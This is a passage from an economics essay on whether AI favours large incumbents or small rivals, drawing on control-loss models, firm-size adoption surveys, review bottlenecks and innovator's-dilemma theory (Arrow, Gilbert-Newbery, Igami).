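where h is the worker's skill, φ is how much the task rewards skill, A is the capability of the AI, and α is how useful it is for the task. The AI's contribution doesn't depend on who is using it. If an expert produces 100 and a novice 20, and AI adds 60 to each, they produce 160 and 80. The expert used to be worth five novices and is now worth two.

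As evidence, Chen and Meng cite a study of customer support in which AI raised novices' rate of resolving problems by 35 percent and did nothing for the best workers. That fits the claim that AI narrows differences, but not quite the equation, which gives everyone the same absolute gain. AI seems instead to have brought novices closer to a standard the best workers already met. They also cite a 2023 study of consultants in which, on tasks beyond AI's competence, stronger workers gained more and weaker ones suffered from relying on it too much. AI has improved a great deal since then, so there are probably fewer such tasks now, but a large staff of experts is still worth having for those that remain.

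Small groups don't necessarily benefit when expertise loses value, though. Chen and Meng argue that the value moves to assets AI can't replicate, such as private data and distribution networks, which are much more concentrated than skill. The market research company may have lost the advantage of its analysts but still own a panel of 100,000 people who have answered its surveys for 20 years. In their model, AI can therefore even out what individual workers can do while widening the gap between firms. Whether total inequality rises depends partly on whether AI is proprietary or a commodity that everyone can buy. They present this only as a proposed mechanism, because the data needed to test it don't yet exist on any scale.

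### What everyone can buy

If every firm can buy AI, it seems unlikely to give any of them a lasting advantage. Carr (2003) made this argument about information technology in *IT doesn’t matter, part 1*. He argued that a resource, however powerful, gives a lasting edge only if it is scarce. Railways and electric power helped the first companies to exploit them, then became ordinary costs for everyone. American companies had assumed that IT must be strategic because it was so powerful, and had raised its share of their capital spending from under 5 percent in 1965 to nearly half by the end of the 1990s.

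In *Much ado about IT*, Vandenbosch and Lyytinen (2004) objected that information technology had contributed to nearly every large strategic success or failure of the previous decade. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because electricity contributed to all of them too. They argued more convincingly that companies that believed Carr would pay less attention to technology and get worse results from it. Firms can differ in how well they use something they all own. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) makes the same point about AI and predicts that the advantage will depend on how widely and responsibly employees use it.

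The management scholar Jay Barney and two co-authors apply the scarcity argument to AI in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*. They say a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to the organization and impossible for others to imitate, and that AI meets only the first test. They think capital, talent and data won't protect a lead in AI for long either, because small models keep improving, universities are training more specialists, and models need less private data than before to learn a new task. The remaining source of advantage is what they call residual heterogeneity, the ability to do something that isn't available to everyone. They expected this to come from human creativity, partly because AI was poor at going beyond its training data. That reason is much less convincing now, but the argument works just as well for a brand or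 a patent.

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models how an advantage in financial trading can shrink as rivals catch up. An investor can pay for more computing power to analyse public information, but if other investors' AI has already done that analysis, their trades have moved the price, and the investor can learn much of the same information from it. In the model's example, the benefit of an upgrade falls by 56 percent, from 0.0233 to 0.0102, as advanced AI becomes widespread. Investors then have less reason to upgrade, so the arms race may slow by itself. This result applies to one kind of market under particular conditions. Lawyers, for example, have no market price from which to infer an opponent's analysis.

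Under the scarcity argument, organizations with the same AI can still be unequal, just as two farms that get the same rain have different harvests if one has ten acres and the other has 1,000. In an article on the BCG Henderson Institute website, Barney and Martin Reeves say they expect AI to remove competitive advantages more often than it creates them, but add that AI may make a firm's advantage more valuable if rivals can't use AI to reproduce it. An incumbent that relied on its analysts will then do badly, while one that relied on its customers may do well with the same AI.

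### Whose bottleneck, and who owns the next one

AI's effect on a particular rivalry depends on whose scarce input has become cheap and who owns the next scarce input. The answers can differ between two businesses that look alike.

In accounting, cheap analysis helps small practices that couldn't afford specialists. Once analysis is cheap, the scarce input is a licensed signature. Small practices already have that, so they should gain on large firms, at least among clients who don't insist on a famous name. An unlicensed start-up gains much less, even with the same AI. In drug research, AI can suggest promising molecules, but somebody still has to test them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl which found that better prediction can speed up discovery but doesn't replace experiments. If large companies own most of the laboratories,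 cheap prediction will help them more than it helps a small group of chemists without a laboratory.

The next scarce input may also be people who know how to get the most out of AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that leading firms are taking a rising share of the AI specialists who change jobs, which doesn't fit Barney's expectation that talent will soon be plentiful. The scarce input may instead belong to neither rival. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect a few companies to dominate the supply of AI models because they control assets such as computing facilities and private training data. Start-ups would then build products on models they don't control. A dominant supplier could raise its prices and take much of what both rivals had gained.

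An input that is scarce today can also become easy to rent. If contract laboratories start testing molecules for anyone at a reasonable price, the three chemists will no longer need their own laboratory, and their next problem will be paying for clinical trials.

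## Bureaucratic drag and the cost of adoption

An organization that buys AI may not use it widely, or may use it widely and still gain little. A company with 10,000 employees might buy each of them a licence in January and find in June that 3,000 use theirs, mostly to tidy up emails. Adoption friction is anything that delays or reduces an organization's gain from a technology it could already buy. If large organizations have more friction than small groups, equal access to AI won't bring proportional gains, and a small group may slightly narrow the gap even with a rival that has far better complementary assets.

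Price seems to be a minor obstacle to adoption. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Among firms that had not invested in AI, 42 percent thought the technology was too immature, 36 percent said their staff weren't trained to use it, 36 percent were worried about privacy, and only 18 percent cited cost.

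### Instructions that fade on the way down

In large organizations, much of the friction comes from the distance between the people who decide and the people who do the work. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Oliver Williamson, 1967) models this distance. It defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Control loss is the fraction lost as instructions pass down and information passes up.

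Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and drawings in a chain. One chain began with a picture of an owl. After 18 people had each copied the previous person's version, the drawing was recognizably a cat. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, note that people in such chains can be quite satisfied that they passed on everything important.

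If every layer preserves the same fraction α of what it receives, and there are k layers between the leader and the people doing the work, the leader's overall control is

A = αᵏ

Suppose AI raises α from 90 percent to 97 percent, perhaps because staff can ask it what an instruction means instead of guessing.

| Layers | Control at 90% per layer | Control at 97% per layer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
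| 1 | 90% | 97% | 8% |
| 2 | 81% | 94% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 45% |
| 8 | 43% | 78% | 82% |

The same improvement yields a 45 percent gain for an organization with five layers and an 8 percent gain for a group with one. If AI reduces control loss, the most bureaucratic organizations have the most to gain, because a group of three people who share a room has little control loss to begin with. People who expect bureaucracy to hold incumbents back usually treat it as fixed.

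AI could also reduce the number of layers. If each manager supervises ten people, a company with 100,000 workers needs five layers. If AI allows each manager to supervise 18, four layers are enough, and control rises from 59 to 66 percent even though α hasn't changed. But a manager with 18 subordinates has less time for each. If α falls to 87 percent as a result, control is 57 percent, and the company would have done better to keep the fifth layer.

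Williamson thought that control loss was the ultimate limit on the size of firms. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, including a share of the managers' pay, and would bring in $100,000 if everything happened as the leader intended. The company covers its costs as long as at least half of the leader's intention survives. If α is 90 percent per layer, the company can have six layers. If α is 97 percent, it can have 22, which at ten subordinates per manager would require more workers than there are people on Earth. A lack of customers or some other constraint would stop the company's growth long before that, but the example shows how sensitive the limit is to a small change in α.

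Whether AI raises α depends on why control is lost. Some of the loss comes from misunderstanding, which Williamson said would occur even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. AI should help with this, because a director who used to read a summary of six regional summaries can now use it to query 5,000 field reports directly.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not compound at all, and that firms could therefore grow without limit. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their model because it allows a copy to be more faithful than the original. They are right about chains of copies, but someone who can consult the original doesn't have to rely on the copies, and AI makes consulting it much easier. AI can also make the chain lose more information. If managers at all five layers have AI condense the reports they receive,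 and each summary preserves 98 percent of what matters, the company loses another tenth of its control.

The director's attention is also limited. In Williamson's account, an executive who is already fully occupied can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. AI can choose which details to show the director, but he then depends on that selection, much as he used to depend on a deputy.

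The rest of the loss comes from people who understand their instructions but would rather do something else. AI reduces this loss mainly by monitoring them. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking their work. Other economists have disputed the mathematics, but the idea is more relevant when software can check everyone's work all the time. Employees can respond by producing whatever the software rewards, or by getting it rolled back, as local officials in China did with the Zero Trust system.

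Small groups can suffer control loss too. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn extended Williamson's model by letting the quality of communication vary over time, and simulated it. They concluded that every organization, even one without a hierarchy, eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leader lacks the information even to diagnose what is wrong. A simulation can only make such a broad claim plausible. Still, a protest movement with 50,000 volunteers and no formal layers may follow its leaders' intentions less closely than a ministry does, and AI that clarified those intentions could help it a lot.

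### Why a large firm can't simply act like a small one

A large company could buy small firms that are better at some things, leave them alone and interfere only when that would help. It would never do worse than the separate firms and would sometimes do better. By that logic, a single company should end up running the whole economy. Williamson (2009), in *The limits of firms*, points out that economies of scale don't explain why this hasn't happened. A specialized supplier that serves many customers can keep serving them after a merger, so the merged firm keeps the savings.

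Williamson (2009) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that the arrangement depends on four promises that nobody can enforce. The buyer promises to let the acquired business keep what it earns, to interfere only when it expects a net gain, and to report that gain honestly and share it. The people who run the business promise to take good care of assets they no longer own.

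Suppose the large scheduling company buys its three-person competitor and promises the founders 30 percent of the profit from their product. The product makes a profit of $100,000 in the first year, so the founders expect $30,000. But the parent company keeps the accounts and charges the product $60,000 for its share of head office costs. That leaves a profit of $40,000, and the founders get $12,000. Founders who expect this will work less hard from the start, and the company will lose the effort it paid for.

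AI makes some of these promises easier to keep than others. Williamson says that careless use of equipment is discovered late and is hard to prove. Software that inspects machines or code every day could catch it early, so the owner would have less reason to distrust the people running the business. AI does less for the founders, who could use it to check whether $60,000 is an unreasonable charge, but the parent decides which records it can examine and what happens next.

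According to Williamson, the promises would hold if both sides and a costless arbiter all knew the same facts. AI could make an arbiter almost costless. However, the arbiter must also be one that neither side can dismiss, and a firm has the final say in disputes between its own divisions. A company could give up this power by contract, for example by letting an outside auditor's AI set the charges, but it would then lose some of the authority that made buying the small firm attractive.

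Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, sums up the difficulty as one of commitment, because senior managers cannot credibly promise to leave junior ones alone, though he prefers to explain the limits of firms using Ludwig von Mises's work on economic calculation. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, adds that most of Williamson's examples show that a merger weakens incentives, not that interfering is costly in itself. Foss also objects that Williamson assumes courts enforce contracts between separate firms well. In a country where they don't, a promise inside a firm may be worth more than a contract outside it, and large firms should have an advantage.

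Control loss also sometimes protects people lower in the hierarchy. *More on Selective Intervention* describes Oticon, a hearing aid maker that tried a very flat, decentralized organization and found it hard to sustain because managers kept intervening. The paper suggests that steep hierarchies can reduce this problem, since managers at the top know too little about the work below to interfere with it. AI that gives a director a clear view of every team removes that protection. A large company that uses AI to cut its control loss could therefore become less able to leave a good small team alone.

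The founders of a small independent firm keep the profit and nobody above them can change their plans, so they don't need promises from a parent company. Cheaper analysis won't give a division of a large company the same advantage unless the company also finds a way to bind itself to share the profit and leave the division's plans alone.

### Large firms use AI more often

In the United States, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, although these arguments might suggest that they would adopt it late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a biweekly survey of whether businesses have used AI in the past two weeks. In the period that ended on 3 May 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, as did 32 percent of firms with 100 to 249 and fewer than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer.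 Since December, use had grown among firms with at least 20 employees but had not changed significantly among smaller ones.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture manufacturer whose lawyers, recruiters and accountants all used AI could correctly have answered no to the old question. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that the new wording raised reported use by 159 percent in manufacturing (7.5 percentage points) and 47 percent in professional services (10.6 points). Reports in 2025 that suggested large companies were beginning to abandon AI relied on the old question.

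The link between firm size and AI use was also stronger under the new question. Under the old one, all but the largest group of firms reported similar rates. The difference makes sense if large firms do much of their AI work in departments that small firms don't have. AI use in production may really have fallen in 2025, but that can't show that large firms were giving up on AI in general, and the two series can't be combined into a single trend.

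Even the newer figures overstate the lead of large firms, because a company counts as a user however little AI it uses. Allen points out that a firm with more people and more activities is more likely to have some use to report. If each employee has an independent 1 percent chance of using AI in a way the firm would report, a firm with four employees has a 4 percent chance of counting as a user and a firm with 250 has a 92 percent chance, even though employees at both are equally likely to use it.

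How widely a firm uses AI is therefore more informative than whether it uses AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the Census survey that covered November 2025 to January 2026. In that period, 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in at least one business function. But 57 percent of these firms used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Staff used AI for their own tasks at 23 percent of firms, sometimes where the firm itself reported no use. Other firms had adopted AI, but their staff didn't use it for their tasks. Only 2 percent of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

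Firms that used AI in more functions also performed better commercially. Broad use may have improved their performance, or successful firms may have had the money and managers to attempt it.

AI adoption varies differently with a firm's age than with its size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, with higher rates at younger and more productive firms. That figure is much higher than the Census Bureau's, probably in large part because most American firms are tiny and the Census sample reflects that. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

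Young firms are usually small, so a survey that compares firms only by size mixes the effects of age and size. A ten-person software company founded last year and a ten-person plumbing business founded in 1985 are in the same size group. If only the software company uses AI, the group's average won't show the difference between them.

### Gains by size, losses by age

The best evidence that large firms also gain more comes from Europe. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses an annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States, covering 2019 to 2024. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger, more innovative and better managed already, so a simple comparison would credit AI with the effects of those traits. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore matched each European firm with the five most similar American firms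 of the same size class and sector. They counted the European firm as an adopter if most of its five matches used AI, whether or not it used AI itself.

On this measure, AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, with no significant effect on employment. The result differed greatly by size.

| Employees | Estimated effect on productivity | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −6% | −19% to +7% |
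| 10 to 49 | −4% | −13% to +5% |
| 50 to 249 | +4% | −1% to +9% |
| 250 or more | +8% | +3% to +13% |

The ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, show a clear gain only for the largest firms. But the study didn't establish that small firms gain nothing, because a 4 percent gain falls within the range for every group.

The design has two limitations. The survey treated "big data analytics and artificial intelligence" as one category, which includes much older software than the chatbots small firms can now rent. The matching may also fail to separate the effects of AI from those of good management. It pairs firms partly on whether they innovate and whether they monitor their performance closely, but the productivity comparison doesn't adjust for those two traits. A well-run European firm will therefore tend to match well-run American firms that use AI, and some of its higher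 productivity may come from good management.

Still, a size advantage is plausible, because larger firms can spread the cost of fitting AI to their work. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the gain from AI was about 2.4 percentage points larger for each additional 1 percent of total assets that a firm invested in software and data, and 5.9 points larger for each additional 1 percent invested in training. Large firms in the Baslandze survey planned to spend 31 percent of their 2026 AI budgets on developing their own systems, compared with 24 percent at firms with fewer than 500 employees. The smaller firms invested somewhat more in AI per employee, but the median one expected to spend only $12,500 that year, which is enough for many subscriptions but very little custom software.

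Among American manufacturers, age seems to be the obstacle. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturers about their AI use in 2017 and 2021. They found a J-curve, in which performance falls after a firm adopts a technology and later rises above its starting level. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity in the short run, even after they adjusted for many plant characteristics.

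Older plants accounted for much of the loss. According to McElheran and colleagues, these plants dropped structured management practices that had worked well, such as monitoring production targets, and this can explain about half of their loss. AI users also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers in the short run. New plants have fewer routines to disrupt, but a plant that had spent 20 years learning to run smoothly with little stock had to rearrange its process and ran worse for a time.

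McElheran and colleagues also estimated a much larger loss, about 44 percent, by comparing plants according to whether a shortage of AI skills had held back adoption. This figure applies only to businesses that adopt AI or not depending on whether they face that shortage, and not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted it anyway. The method also assumes that a skills shortage affects productivity only through AI, which is hard to be sure of. The size of the estimates is still changing, though their direction has been more stable. An April 2025 draft put the large estimate at around 60 percentage points and attributed one-third of older plants' losses to abandoned practices, instead of half.

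Plants that survived the early losses did better later. Among the younger ones, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use went with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But these figures cover only the survivors. Suppose adopting AI costs a plant $300,000 in the first year and $100,000 in the second, and then brings in $200,000 a year. The plant recovers its money by the end of the fourth year, but only if it can find $400,000 to cover the first two. An old company may lose more than a start-up but have enough savings to cope, and the start-up may run out of money even if it needs much less.

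The European and American results are compatible because the studies controlled for different things. Aldasoro and colleagues found an advantage for large firms when comparing firms of similar age, while McElheran and colleagues found an advantage for young firms after adjusting for size. McElheran and colleagues also found a benefit of size, since plants that didn't use AI appeared to become more productive when other plants in the same company used it. A young company with 5,000 employees could therefore have both advantages, and a family firm with 15 employees and 40-year-old routines could have neither.

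For a start-up, then, a rival's age matters as well as its size. The start-up may gain ground for several years while a large, old manufacturer reorganizes, but it can't count on that delay if its large rival is young. These data mostly concern earlier kinds of AI, and a chatbot that helps with letters probably disrupts a factory much less than a system that schedules its machines.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three. A gain that small would hardly change how a large firm compares with a small one, even if only one of them got it.

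### Work that waits for review

A firm can produce much more work with AI and still deliver no more to its customers, because someone has to check the work and fit it in with the firm's other work. Suppose a contract takes six hours to draft and four to review. AI cuts the drafting to 1.2 hours, but its mistakes are hard to spot, so the review takes six. The total falls from ten hours to 7.2.

A lawyer who works alone benefits from AI at once, because she can move her own time from drafting to reviewing. But if a company with 60 drafters and 40 reviewers switches every contract to AI and nobody changes jobs, its drafters will produce far more than its reviewers can read.

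| Contracts finished each week | Lawyer working alone | Company with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4.0 | 400 |
| With AI, everyone in the same job | 5.6 | 267 |
| With AI, after 43 drafters become reviewers | – | 553 |

The company's output falls by a third and then rises to 38 percent above its starting level, which is almost the same proportional gain as the lawyer's. This J-curve is caused entirely by the division of labour. Its length depends on how quickly 43 people can learn to review contracts, whether they have the authority to approve them, and whether the head of drafting is willing to lose most of the department. The lawyer's gain relative to the company is therefore largest during the reorganization and mostly disappears afterwards.

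The company could also let AI do some of the reviewing, but it would then have to accept contracts that no person had read in full. A company with a reputation to protect and enough money to be worth suing may be slower to accept that than a small firm. If AI becomes reliable enough, this bottleneck will disappear, but the customer's own lawyers may still need a week to answer.

A survey of finance executives by Baslandze and colleagues found a gap that fits this account. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, but their separate estimates of its effects on revenue and employee numbers implied a gain of only 0.6 percent. AI may have made work faster without increasing sales, or the extra sales may not have arrived yet. Baslandze and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because the executives' forecasts for 2026 implied a gain of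 1.8 percent, matching the gain they reported for 2025. But these forecasts may prove wrong, and the executives may also have overestimated how much time AI was saving.

Large companies have taken decades to rebuild their work around a new machine. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied AT&T, the American telephone company, which once had operators connect every call by hand. At one point, operators made up more than half of its workforce. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start introducing it until the late 1910s and didn't finish until the late 1970s.

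Connecting a call was a simple, well-defined task, but nearly every other part of the business depended on how operators did it. Before AT&T could switch calls automatically, customers needed dial telephones and numbers that a machine could use, and the company needed another way to record calls for billing. AT&T had to adapt both its organization and the equipment before the two could work together. Even then, automatic switching at first paid for itself only in large markets, because connecting calls by hand became much harder as a network grew. A town with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million.

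Some small independent telephone companies installed automatic exchanges in the 1890s, more than 20 years before AT&T did. They had less to reorganize, as start-ups adopting AI do now. But AT&T remained the dominant American telephone company for most of the twentieth century. It owned the long-distance network and had the most subscribers to call, and for much of that time regulation shielded it from competition. Adopting automatic exchanges late cost AT&T money, but callers tired of waiting for an operator had few other companies they could switch to.

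## The innovator's dilemma

AT&T was slow to adopt automatic switching because it had so much to rebuild. Other companies could adopt a technology quickly but hold back because it would hurt their existing business. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described the best-known version of this problem in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. He argued that good management can itself cause respected companies to fail.

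In Christensen's theory, established firms keep improving a product for their most demanding customers until it does more than ordinary customers need. A small firm then offers something simpler and usually cheaper to people the established firms neglect, at the bottom of the market or outside it. The new product is not good enough for the established firms' best customers, so the firms see little profit in it and ignore it. But the small firm improves it until mainstream customers want it too, and by then the established firms have trouble catching up.

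A start-up that begins with a better product for the best customers is not disruptive in this sense, however much damage it does. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, complained that people use the word for any newcomer that shakes up an industry. The definition remains unsettled, and Konno (2026) proposed another after reviewing 149 documents.

The innovator's dilemma can look just like adoption friction from outside, since the incumbent is late in both cases. The difference matters to a small rival because an incumbent struggling to retrain its staff will probably catch up once they are trained, while one protecting an old product may hold back a new one that it could launch next month.

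### Why a capable firm holds back

Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why a monopolist may have little to gain from a new product. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year as the only seller of a product, and a replacement that makes it obsolete would earn $120 million. The company would gain only $20 million a year by introducing the replacement, but a newcomer with no existing product would gain all $120 million. If developing it costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer has good reason to go ahead and the incumbent doesn't. Economists call this the replacement effect. When a firm's new product takes sales from its old one, they call it cannibalization.

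Arrow's incumbent is acting rationally when it keeps its old product, because it earns more that way as long as nobody else can introduce the new one. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, says this fits common sense, because a firm with substantial profits has an interest in protecting the status quo.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described a different obstacle in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). Some new products use familiar parts but connect them in a new way. Firms tend to organize their departments around the parts of the existing product, so their engineers may understand every part of the new one and still miss what has changed. Henderson and Clark studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. When Canon brought out a new machine, engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined it and decided it was a copy of their own because they overlooked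 how differently its parts worked together.

A hospital software company could make the same mistake with AI. If separate teams build its software for staff rotas, reports and payroll, each may add an AI assistant to its own screen. A start-up might build a single agent that does all three jobs and hardly needs a screen.

A firm can also hold back because it depends on its existing customers. Christensen and Joseph Bower argued in 1996 that companies able to innovate may still fail when an innovation doesn't serve the foreseeable needs of their current customers. A manager whose project would please the ten largest customers will usually get money before a colleague whose buyers don't exist yet. Here the firm overlooks a possible profit, whereas Arrow's monopolist sees the profit and decides it isn't worth having. A new chief executive might correct the oversight, but one who took over Arrow's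 monopoly would still find that the new product replaced profits the firm already earned.

### When the monopolist pays more

Arrow's monopolist can wait because nobody else can introduce the new product. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, as Gilbert describes it in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whichever spends more gets it.

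Suppose now that the new product is an improvement but the old one can still compete with it. If the incumbent gets the patent, it keeps its monopoly and earns $120 million a year. If the newcomer gets it, competition pushes prices down, and the newcomer earns $50 million and the incumbent $40 million. The newcomer will therefore pay up to $50 million a year for the patent. The incumbent will pay up to $80 million, the difference between $120 million and $40 million. In general, the incumbent will outbid the newcomer when

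M − D₁ > D₂

where M is the profit of a monopolist with the new product, D₁ is the incumbent's profit if it has to compete, and D₂ is the newcomer's. Moving D₁ to the other side gives M > D₁ + D₂, so the incumbent wins whenever one monopolist earns more than two competitors do together. That is usually true, because competitors undercut each other.

If the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent's advantage disappears. D₁ is then zero and D₂ equals M, so both sides will pay up to $120 million.

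The two theories differ mainly in how seriously the incumbent takes the threat of a newcomer. The incumbent's gain from introducing the product depends on how likely it thinks a newcomer is to introduce it otherwise.

| Chance that a newcomer will act | Incumbent's gain if the old product can still compete | Incumbent's gain if the old product becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $20 million |
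| 50% | $50 million | $70 million |
| 100% | $80 million | $120 million |
| *Newcomer's gain, for comparison* | *$50 million* | *$120 million* |

With no threat from a newcomer, the incumbent has the weak incentive Arrow described, whether or not its old product could still compete. If the old product could still compete, the incumbent has more reason to act than the newcomer once it thinks the newcomer is more likely than not to act. If the old product would become worthless, the incumbent has less reason to act than the newcomer unless it is certain the newcomer will act, in which case their incentives are equal.

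Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which spending on research makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The incumbent invests less than its challenger if the discovery would wipe out the old product. Gilbert adds that the incumbent can invest more than the challenger when the old product is a close substitute for the new one. In some plausible numerical examples, it invests more than twice as much.

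Pre-emption also works only if the patent shuts out every other newcomer. If AI makes programming cheap enough for ten start-ups to try ten different designs, an incumbent has no reason to spend $80 million keeping out one of them, because the others can still enter. The incumbent must also have a monopoly to protect. Gilbert cites work by John Vickers showing that, in an industry with many similar firms, a newcomer can have a stronger incentive than any of them to patent a small cost reduction.

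### Disk drives

Christensen's classic example was the disk drive industry, where a new group of firms tended to rise with each smaller size of disk. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) tried to measure why the older firms were late and concluded that cannibalization could explain at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and newcomers.

Igami's 2013 draft of the same study explains the method in detail and gives a slightly lower estimate, 51 percent. Across several changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the new drives, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers. Igami focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which competed directly because both went into desktop computers. The data covered 1981 to 1998 and came from an annual industry directory.

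Igami estimated how readily buyers would switch between the two sizes and how much profit each kind of firm could make, and inferred the cost of introducing the new drive from what firms actually did. Igami used these estimates to build a model in which firms decide each year whether to carry on, leave or introduce the new drive, then reran it with one influence removed at a time. The gap in the table is the share of newcomers that had introduced the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

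| Version of the model | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All influences included | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore cannibalization | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore the chance to pre-empt rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and newcomers face the same costs | 51.7 |

Both theories therefore describe real effects, at least in this industry. Cannibalization discouraged incumbents from introducing the new drive, and the wish to pre-empt rivals encouraged them, but not enough to close the gap. In the model, the incumbents' yearly chance of introducing the drive rose to 37 percent by about 1988 and then fell to 1 percent. By then around a dozen firms were making the drive, and an incumbent that had not yet introduced it had little to gain from doing so.

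Incumbents also had lower costs than newcomers, which makes it harder to blame their delay on bureaucracy. Igami suggests that much of their apparent organizational inertia may have been a reasonable response to cannibalization. However, the newcomers' costs included setting up a business, and they could recover much of that by selling the business. Igami acknowledges that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself.

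The estimates depend heavily on the model. It assumes that firms correctly foresaw demand and production costs, which rules out the managerial neglect Christensen describes. Disk makers also shared a fairly clear idea of what the next drive would look like. Companies deciding what to do about AI have much less information, so misjudgement may explain more of their delays.

### The 77 cases

Christensen's two main books on disruption give 77 examples of it. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked about 80 experts whether those examples fitted the theory. The experts included academics, financial analysts, historians of the industries and people who had worked in those industries. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) gives the counts.

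| Element of the theory | Cases that had it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Seven of the 77 cases had all four elements, not many more than the about 4.5 expected by chance if the elements were unrelated. The method also favoured the theory, because Christensen and his co-author had picked the examples, and when experts on a case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh sided with whoever agreed with Christensen.

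Digitopoly argues that the test is too literal. A firm can serve its customers well and still fall to a disruptive rival, so the test shouldn't require improvement beyond their needs. It also argues that the theory applies only to the 53 cases with improving incumbents. Baatartogtokh replied that Christensen discusses excessive improvement at length because it creates the opening for the newcomer. Without that requirement, the totals alone would allow anywhere from seven to 47 cases to pass.

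Even a perfect score would not have shown that the theory can predict anything. The 77 cases are all supposed examples of disruption, so they don't show how many small firms entered a neglected market with a poor product and failed.

King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, attributes the seven cases that match the theory to other causes, including old commitments in steel, changing economies of scale in meat packing and the laws of probability in online retailing. If 50 start-ups attack one incumbent and each has an independent 5 percent chance of displacing it, the incumbent has a 92 percent chance of being displaced, even though any given start-up will probably fail. If AI makes start-ups cheaper to launch, it could therefore put incumbents in more danger without giving any one small group good odds.

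### Hours, seats and advertisements

AI doesn't threaten an incumbent that uses it to lower costs while customers keep buying the same thing at the same price. An insurer that saves $2 on each of ten million claims keeps $20 million without losing any existing revenue. Gilbert's review found modest support for the idea that large firms profit more from improvements of this kind. The same AI becomes a threat when it reduces the amount of whatever the incumbent charges for.

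A law firm that bills by the hour might charge $4,000 for a contract that takes ten hours. If AI cuts the work to two hours and the rate stays the same, the firm earns $800, though it could still do well if other clients fill the remaining eight hours. If they don't, the firm will struggle to compete with a new firm that charges a flat $1,500, because the new firm gains $1,500 from each contract while the old one would have to give up $2,500 to match the price. An old firm that already charged a flat $4,000 would also have to cut its price eventually, but it would keep the whole saving until then. Two firms with the same lawyers and the same AI can therefore have opposite incentives to use it because they bill differently.

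Software companies that charge a fee for each user, or seat, face a similar problem. A company that charges $100 per seat per month earns $20,000 a month from a customer with 200 support staff. If it also sells an AI agent that does half of their work, the customer may cancel 100 seats, so the agent has to bring in more than $10,000 a month to increase the company's revenue. A start-up with no seat revenue to lose could sell a similar agent for $3,000 a month and still come out ahead.

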